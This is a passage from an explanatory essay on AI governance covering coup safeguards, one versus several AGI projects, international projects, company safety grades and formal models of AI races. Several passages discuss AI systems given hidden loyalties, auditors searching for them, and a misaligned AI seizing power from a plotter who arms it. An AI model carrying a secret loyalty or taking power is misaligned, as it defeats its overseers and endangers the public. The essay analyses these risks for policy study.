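Davidson and colleagues want developers to add rules against helping with coups to their models' published specifications and their government contracts. Independent groups would try to make the models break those rules, and auditors would search the models, their training data and the code for hidden loyalties. Security would have to be strong enough to stop senior executives as well as outsiders. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power and give several independent parties access to their best systems. Governments would make all this a condition of doing business, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

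A leader with the power to stage a coup might cancel these measures first. The paper acknowledges this, but argues that a leader could not remove some of them alone, such as oversight by a legislature. Some people may also consider seizing power only if it looks easy. Since today's leaders can't be sure who will be in a position to stage a coup, each has a reason to support rules that would bind the others.

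Buying from several suppliers might protect an army less than expected. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of selling robots secretly loyal to someone else. With one supplier, the whole force has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal. With three equal suppliers, the chance that most of the force is disloyal falls to about 3 percent, but the chance that at least a third of it is disloyal rises to 27 percent. If a few battalions can take a capital while the other units wait, using several suppliers could make a coup more likely. It helps only if the loyal units will fight, so they would have to be designed to do so without being easy to provoke.

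Sharing powerful systems also has risks, since each institution with access to a system is another place it could be stolen from. Fearon's concern that small groups could use AGI to make biological weapons is a reason to restrict access, whereas Davidson and colleagues' concern is a reason to widen it. A government might try to address both by letting courts, legislators and rival companies use systems that refuse to help with weapons, though those systems might be weaker than the ones the executive keeps.

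Another objection is that a plotter would have to trust the AI. He would be giving it weapons and removing the people who might stop it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues agree that a coup might last only until the AI did so. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one would make loss of control more likely. If AI systems seized a country and handed it to the person who had told them to, that would suggest that alignment had worked. Lasting human coups are therefore mainly a danger if people can control AI, which is also when it matters most who wins.

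In those futures, coups weaken the argument for an American lead. In the earlier example, the chance of permanent autocracy was 10 percent after an American win and 60 percent after a Chinese one, for a gap of 0.40. If the risk of an AI-enabled coup raised only the American figure, to 30 percent, the gap would fall to 0.24. China's figure might rise too, since someone could also use AI to seize an autocratic state. But China has less freedom to lose, and according to the paper, the safeguards it proposes are designed for democracies.

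### One project or several

A single national project, like the one the USCC proposed, could slow down at a dangerous moment without a domestic competitor overtaking it. Several competing companies would find this harder, and the number of competitors can affect how much risk each one takes. But fewer outsiders would understand a sole project's mistakes. Companies can learn about one another's mistakes by testing one another's products and hiring one another's unhappy staff, whereas a classified project could keep a serious accident secret from almost everyone who might have learned from it.

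The effect on security is also uncertain. Today's AI companies could not keep out a determined state. A government could offer better protection, with vetted staff and isolated buildings, and would have one site to protect instead of several. But that site would hold everything worth stealing, so foreign intelligence services would concentrate on it. The Manhattan Project had army security and strict rules about who could know what, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

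The difference is clearest for concentration of power. Davidson and colleagues think the danger of a coup is significantly higher if there is only one leading project. Auditors with weaker AI than the project they were inspecting might miss a hidden loyalty in its AI, and no other company would have a system good enough to help them. They advise governments to avoid merging projects unless merging is needed to reduce other risks. In 2024, researchers at Forethought, the institute where Davidson works, examined the case for a single Western project. They considered its effects on racing and security unclear, since a merger would end competition between American companies but might alarm China. The greater concentration of power was a major reason for their doubts about the project.

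An executive at any AI project might use their position to seize power, so having several projects would not remove that danger. It would help most if the projects stayed close in ability. If one company automated its research six months before the others, it could end up in much the same position as a sole national project, but run by a chief executive instead of a president.

Private companies also have less freedom than the comparison suggests, because governments can order them to stop. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department told the company to suspend access on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Indian broadcaster NDTV described the order as a ban on giving foreigners access to Anthropic's Mythos model and reported that the Trump administration lifted it on 30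 June.

Companies can also refuse governments. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. But a company may not know how a customer uses a system it has supplied. After reports linked Anthropic's technology to a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used it. He added that such a use would not break the company's rules, because a person had made the final decision. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Sabina Nong, who led the index's research, objected that the rules cover kinds of use and not results. If the state can use a private system without telling its maker, the maker's good intentions offer limited protection.

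Companies differ in who has the final say and who profits. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI and held shares in it worth about $130 billion after a reorganisation in October 2025. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a growing share of the company's board, and eventually most of it. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement. Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary profit-making company.

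These structures can change quickly, whereas a country's constitution usually takes longer to change. In April 2023, Elon Musk's xAI became a "benefit corporation", with a legal duty to consider society as well as shareholders. It gave up that status in May 2024 but was still claiming it in court a year later. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

### Sharing the project or the profits

An international project would put several governments in charge. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would fund it, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else.

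If a joint project between governments worked, it would remove the pressure to finish before a competitor. It would also make open abuse harder, since a president who wanted to use the system against his opponents would need other governments to agree. It might be the only arrangement that gave any control over AGI to people in member countries that have no chance of building it themselves.

A joint project's voting rules would govern the orders that members give, but not what a few engineers put into the system. If those engineers gave it a secret loyalty, no independent laboratory would have a comparable system to help detect it. The country hosting the data centres could also send in troops. Employing staff from many countries might make theft easier, although theft would matter less if every likely thief were already a member. The hardest part would be starting the project, because China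 and the United States would both have to give up their own projects and verify that the other had done so. China would see a body that included only America's allies as another competitor.

Under Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal (2025), companies would continue to build AGI, but with stronger corporate governance and government rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that this is more practical than a Manhattan Project or an international laboratory, particularly if AGI is close, because companies, shareholders and company law already exist.

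His proposal would do more to spread profits than to spread control. A Kenyan pension fund with shares in an American AI company would gain if the company became very rich, and might have a vote at its annual meeting. But the fund's ownership would depend on American courts, and the American government could nationalise the company or direct its work. People with no savings would gain only if somebody bought shares for them. Having foreign shareholders might still discourage a seizure, since the government would be taking property from investors in many countries at once, but a government on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage might not care.

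In its charter, OpenAI promises a more modest form of cooperation. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values is close to building AGI, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. But OpenAI would have to decide whether a competitor met that description at the time when it would have the most to lose by admitting it.

### How far today's companies differ

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute compares the safety practices of nine AI companies in its index. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

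| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
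| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

These grades come from the report's main table, which doesn't always match the text. At one point in the text, OpenAI has a C+ overall, although its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. According to the text, no company scored above C− on existential safety, but the best grade in the table is D+.

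The grades for existential safety are the most relevant here, because they concern plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans. The graders found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy. Those companies scored higher than the rest because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers. One grader described Anthropic's plan as "sensible but entirely inadequate". This weakness is partly hidden in the overall score, where existential safety has the same weight as information sharing, which includes whether a company publishes its system prompts.

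The report also examines who can stop a dangerous project. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body, if any, could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Meta's safety framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's doesn't specify who decides. Several leading companies have also weakened earlier promises to pause. On this evidence, the chief executive is the person best placed to stop most of these projects, and is also one of the people Davidson and colleagues worry about.

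Employees who speak up could provide another check. The Future of Life Institute rated the companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten and gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored above 1, though missing information counted as zero. A company's conduct can also fall short of its policy. The graders criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company. Even a strong policy would lose much of its value if AI systems replaced the employees it protects.

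One reason not to rely too heavily on the grades is that the institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and some of the graders do similar work. David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur runs an organisation that campaigns for regulation. A panel that thought existential risk negligible would presumably have graded the plans differently, though this doesn't make the grades wrong. Another reason is that one indicator, whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, measures agreement with a policy at least as much as safe conduct.

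Most of the evidence is public, so the institute can't always distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. For example, it could not judge how well companies protect their models from theft. It sent a survey to all nine companies, and only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Replying was itself an indicator, so silence could lower a grade directly as well as leave gaps in the evidence. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV. (NDTV's article swaps the positions of Z.ai and DeepSeek.) Mistral's models are open-weight, so its objection is reasonable for safeguards that depend on keeping control of a model, but a company can publish a plan for handling dangerous capabilities however it distributes its models.

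Comparing countries is also difficult because American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies work under binding rules and official standards that make such documents less necessary. The institute gave its graders a guide to Chinese regulation to help them allow for this. On average, the five American companies scored 1.8 and the three Chinese ones 0.7. But the American scores range from 2.66 to 0.65, and both Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI. Anyone using these scores to decide who should build advanced AI first would therefore need to know which American company was leading.

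Krishan asked whether the top three do better because they are American or because they are rich companies with long experience of the problem. Tegmark declined to speculate. Nobody can convert these grades into chances of losing control, and a D+ on existential safety may differ little from an F. One grader thought companies were presenting their products as safer than their competitors' when the differences were marginal for the largest risks.

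## How competition lowers safety: the formal models

How carefully a company works may depend on its rivals as well as its own management. If it thinks another company is about to finish, it has a reason to shorten its tests, and the rival then has the same reason to shorten its own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this idea into a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in a journal in 2016). Many later models of AI races adapt it by changing one or two assumptions.

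### The 2013 model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

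Precautions therefore slow a team down, and µ measures how much skill matters relative to them. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the weakest possible team would by becoming the strongest. If µ is 10, skill usually decides the race and dropping precautions helps little.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. When enmity is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

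Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The cut therefore gains the team *se* × ε/µ.
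- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams, every team chooses complete safety. When there are two teams and both µ and *e* equal 1, each team chooses a safety level *s* of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity raises *s* to 1 and reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

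If each team privately knows its own capability *x*, the equilibrium is:

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams and *e* = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds when µ = 1. Its safety level therefore averages one-third, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, a fully committed second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. This is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of Δ/*e*, again capped at 1. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by one-third on average, so at *e* = 1 the chance of disaster is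 again 67 percent.

These are the chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Own capability | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | Nothing | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | Own capability | 83% | 72% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% |

### The danger in caring who wins

Enmity is the difference between how a team values its own success and how it values a rival's. In the earlier example, developer A valued a future under its own control at 1 and one under B's control at 0.6, so its enmity is 0.4. If B feels the same way about A, and each knows its own capability, the chance of disaster in this model is 52 percent. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe a team that considers a rival's rule worse than extinction.

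So the belief that it matters who wins creates the same danger whether or not it is true, because the teams act on what they believe. Two teams that would govern equally well could run a 67 percent risk of disaster because each was convinced that the other would govern terribly. Rendall and colleagues worry that real officials might reason this way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

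Enmity can also come from other motives. A company may think its rival's AI would be fine for the world but still fear losing customers to it. Convincing both companies that either would be a decent winner would reduce their enmity without eliminating it.

A small reduction in enmity may also achieve less than the model's simplest case suggests. When two teams know only their own capabilities and µ is 1, the formula gives a 33 percent chance of disaster even as enmity approaches zero. A weak team will probably lose, and lower safety harms it only if it wins, so it will cut its precautions even for a very small reward. A slightly stronger team then has to cut its own to stay ahead, and so on up the scale of capability. At exactly zero enmity, no team gains by winning, so none has a reason to cut precautions.

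### When knowledge and extra rivals help or hurt

In the table, teams that know nothing are always the safest. Armstrong and colleagues call this an "information hazard". A team has a stronger reason to skimp on safety if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether skimping would win it the race.

Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much skill matters. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 3, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 15 percent if each knows only its own, and 30 percent if each knows everyone's. Public knowledge is worse here because even two excellent teams will take risks if their capabilities are close. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others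 are weak too, which happens less often than two teams being close.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. At µ = 5, it lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, because with five teams the winner is less likely to be a weak team that takes risks.

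Governments have good reasons not to keep AI progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which is one way to reduce enmity. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy a race encourages would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

### What the model leaves out

The teams compete for a single prize and choose their safety level once. They can't slow down together, see whether a rival has slowed down, or learn from an accident short of disaster. They are all equally hostile to one another. The team with the highest score wins for certain, and only its precautions affect the risk of disaster. Disaster is equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, so no team can escape the consequences of its own accident.

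The model also assumes that safety work always slows development. On LessWrong's *ai arms race* page, a reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make AI that works in the real world. A coding assistant that deletes its user's files, for example, is unsafe and hard to sell, so competition could lead developers to prevent such failures. The model applies better to work that protects against rare or distant dangers, such as checking whether an AI that behaves well is hiding other aims, because customers are unlikely to notice if a company skips it.

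### Adding luck

A weaker research team sometimes makes a discovery first by luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this luck to a two-state version of the model. Each state's score is still its capability minus its safety, but a higher score now only makes winning more likely. A state whose score is higher by *d* has odds of exp(*md*) to 1 of winning, where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives a 95 percent chance.

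When *m* is close to zero, the race is nearly a lottery and neither state has much reason to cut safety. Very decisive races are more dangerous. Whether public information adds to the danger also depends on decisiveness. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart and harder if they find they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. The 2013 paper found public information more dangerous at high enmity because in its model the team with even the slightest lead is certain to win.

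They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser tests a dangerous system too, both states become less careful, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness as winner and can benefit from the other's care. This resembles the earlier case of a second country reaching AGI a few months after the first.

### When better safety research backfires

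In the 2013 model, no one can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to use a technology or hold off. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that is safer because the state understands it better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe.

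In this model, making the technology safer can increase the overall chance of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and each use of the most powerful version carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20 percent, neither state uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If it is below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version at every stage. Reducing the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would become willing to risk using the most powerful version. A larger reduction, to 1 or 2 percent, would make a disaster less likely.

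Economists call this *risk compensation*. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Risk compensation is most likely to reverse the benefit of safety research when enmity is low, because rivals who feel little enmity would otherwise have held back. Bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version, in which case any improvement in its safety helps. Enmity never reduces the risk in this model.

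Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. If a state is behind, dreads losing and has a reasonable chance of success with what it already knows, it may gamble immediately. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance with a technology it understood better. But a state too far behind to win by gambling will usually wait, and helping it catch up may make the race more dangerous. The 2013 model can't produce a trailing team that gambles out of desperation, because its teams gain nothing from waiting.

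The model allows only three levels of knowledge, so we can't use it to estimate how long a lead must be to make a rival desperate. It does suggest that the same American lead over China could be dangerous or fairly safe, depending on how bad Beijing thinks losing would be and on what Chinese developers could do with their existing systems.

### Companies that can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate whatever they do, and there is danger only when the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge. Each company sees how capable the other is and can respond.

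When the danger is low enough, both companies race. When it is high, they develop AI only as fast as safety knowledge allows, because neither wants to lose its future profits in a disaster. In between, either pattern can last. A company may hold back because it expects its rival to do the same and knows that if it starts racing, its rival will too.

A simple case shows how much danger profit-seeking companies might accept. Suppose the rate of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Starting level with safety knowledge, the two companies then do better by pacing together than by racing together when:

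rate of disaster > (1 − g) × growth rate of profits when both race

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If profits would grow by 10 percent a year in a race and safety advances at half the top speed, the threshold is 5 percent a year. Below that, both companies are better off racing, even though disaster would be almost certain over a century. The companies count only their own lost profits, so any concern for the rest of humanity would make them more cautious. Even above the threshold, each may keep racing if it expects the other to.

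Transparency helps these companies hold back. If each can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In the 2013 model, transparency has the opposite effect because each team makes a single choice and can never react to what it learns.

### Danger to oneself and danger to everyone

Other models differ in whom a disaster harms. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an evolutionary model by The Anh Han and colleagues, careless developers move faster and spend nothing on precautions, but they risk a disaster that wipes out only their own winnings. In an evolutionary model, developers tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others rather than work out the best response to their rivals.

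*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a related model in which unsafe players risk a setback of their own. When the maximum chance of a setback is 10 percent and players copy success fairly reliably, always playing unsafe does best. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start unsafe and then respond to what the rival does, and at 90 percent it is to start safe and then respond.

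Self-interest can therefore protect against accidents that ruin only the company responsible, if those accidents are likely enough. It protects less well against a disaster that kills everyone, because the people at a company that avoids causing one can still die in a disaster that a rival causes.

### More companies, or more money for each

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, a larger fraction goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Once there are enough companies, they race even though each expects that achieving AGI would leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company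 whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every company more resources brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI less dangerous because the companies spend some of them on safety. In the 2013 model, by contrast, more safety directly reduces speed, and a team can't use extra resources to increase both. The possibility that extra resources improve safety is also a reason not to assume that restricting computing power always makes AI safer.

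Competition doesn't always cause haste. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may delay releasing their systems to learn from their rivals' experiments, which they couldn't do in a race that ends with the first success. In this model, a race to the bottom is more likely when companies use similar technology.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons for racing. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. He compares competing laboratories with laboratories that must all follow one rule, set to maximise their joint value.

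| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by a year at most | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

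A laboratory in this model slows down only if another month of delay reduces the danger by enough. For *N* racing laboratories, the required reduction in cumulative hazard is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the answer is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule it is 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from the prize, but some arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds.

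Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are not predictions. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to match. The model therefore can't show that the prize is what drives real companies. The unlimited common rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06 percent of computing power. Delay helps only because laboratories keep learning about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, Gan's common rule would not slow them down at all.

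Gan's model shows a milder form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found. In his model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The chance would fall further, but the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which leaves less for customers. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits under a voluntary White House accord. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, for similar reasons.

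Gan's most surprising result is that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately. This is compatible with the 2013 warning about information, because a team that knows only how close its rival is has a reason to cut corners, while a team can't get ahead that way if everyone shares all their findings. Real publication would be slower and less complete. It would also reach foreign competitors, and terrorists might use it, but Gan's model includes neither group.

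The models differ on whether one careful company can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when one company credibly promises caution. In Gan's model, rivals might slow down, speed up or do nothing, depending on how large the prize is compared with what they would have without it. Even when rivals slow down, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

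### Has competition shortened real safety work?

None of these formal models was built from records of how long companies spend on safety. To show that competition had shortened safety testing, researchers would need to know how long a company planned to test an AI system, how long the testing took, and whether a rival's progress explained the difference. Companies rarely publish their plans, and even a clear fall in testing time could have another cause, such as better automated tests.

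The resignations of safety researchers are more direct evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites The Economist's account of several who left leading laboratories in 2024, some from OpenAI's superalignment team, because they thought release schedules were taking precedence over safety. They had seen the work from inside, but they were a small group who had already decided to leave, and the paper reports their complaints second-hand and without measurements. Pressure to release a product can also come from customers and investors rather than from a race as defined here. It is similarly hard to tell whether a race caused companies to withdraw safety promises, because a company can have several reasons for doing so.

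Experts who expect competition to reduce safety often reason from other industries. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant recalled similar behaviour by car and chemical companies and expected the pressure on AI companies to be stronger. Another thought AI companies could reduce the competitive pressure quite easily, for instance by policing one another through a jointly owned insurer. These opinions are informed, but they aren't evidence of what AI companies have done.

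History offers clearer examples of governments hurrying because of a rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They use this and three other cases to illustrate their model, but cases chosen as illustrations can't test it. The missile case is also better evidence that fear of a rival speeds up work than that it makes engineers less careful.

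The atomic bomb comes closer to the situation in the models. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start the project and set its pace. But that fear can't explain the decision to go ahead with the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

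Fernández Domingos and Han tested the idea on people. They put participants in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also increased the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

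Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Looking at the data again, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, which raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 in the fullest analysis. They also report that falling behind encouraged unsafe choices, as the paper's title claims, but the evidence for that is weaker. The main effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

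The experiment supports the idea that people match a rival's recklessness, at least in a short game, but it doesn't measure how often AI companies do so. Every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one, and a player's unsafe choices risked only that player's own winnings.

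## Whether racing serves the racer

A government could accept that competition makes AI more dangerous and still decide to race. It only has to believe that racing is better for its own country than letting someone else win, even if the race is bad for the world.

### The case for racing

The simplest argument for racing is that a rival will race regardless, so most of the danger will exist anyway. If China builds a system that nobody can control, Americans will suffer the consequences even if their own laboratories stopped work years earlier. Racing would then add little danger and greatly reduce the chance that a rival ends up in charge.

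A lead could also allow time for caution. Aschenbrenner argues that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to spend extra months on alignment when AI systems were improving fastest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe two more arguments for it. One is that alignment research needs frontier systems. Findings about weak systems may not apply to powerful ones, and powerful ones could do some of the research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human researcher, then use it to align its successors. If safety research advances only when frontier systems do, slowing their development would also slow safety research.

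The other argument is that the benefits would come sooner, including cures for diseases and much faster economic growth. This can't justify much risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence ended death, getting it a year earlier would save fewer of the people now alive than one extra percentage point of extinction risk would be expected to kill.

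Supporters of racing usually see the contest as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with the following payoffs, giving A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and B should do the same. Both then get 2, when they would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Saying that a race is bad for everyone therefore doesn't answer a supporter of racing, who already agrees.

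### How much danger a win is worth

The earlier example can show how much risk a self-interested racer should accept. A's win is worth 1 to A and B's win is worth 0.6, provided that the winner keeps control. Losing control is worth 0. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and the risk of losing control is 10 percent. A can then expect:

0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72

If racing raises A's chance of winning to 80 percent, the part in brackets rises from 0.8 to 0.92. Racing pays as long as 0.92 × (1 − risk) is more than 0.72, which means that the risk must stay below about 22 percent. The limit changes with how much A minds losing and how much racing improves its chances:

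| Worth of B's win to A | A's chance of winning if it races | Racing pays while the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 22% |
| 0 | 80% | 44% |

All these figures are invented, but they show how two sensible people could look at the same danger and disagree about racing. The last row describes someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the risk that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

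Rendall and colleagues warn of a "triple risk" from racing: a country may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of its AI. The calculation above leaves out war. If racing also brought a 10 percent chance of a war that left A with nothing, the 22 percent limit on the risk of losing control would fall to 13 percent.

### Whether speed helps safety

A supporter of racing could reply that a race need not raise the risk much, since it also speeds up alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model compares the most capable system a developer can handle safely at a given time with the most capable system it has built. The developer is safe while the first is more capable than the second.

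Alignment research may well need frontier systems, but in this model, faster development leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability. If a race shortens each generation of AI systems from a year to six months, researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work before the next one arrives.

Much safety research consists of testing whether systems are dangerous. A test can't prevent a disaster if the developer can't stop when a system fails it. Relying on testing to make a race safe therefore means relying on the racers to slow down when the results are bad.

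Other dangers need political solutions. An aligned system wouldn't by itself persuade a losing country not to attack, or stop its owner from using it to seize power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI could help people deliberate, but legislatures and international negotiations can't speed up as much as software research.

### Spending part of the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei takes a middle position. He doesn't want the United States to let China get ahead, but he would give up part of the American lead to proceed more cautiously.

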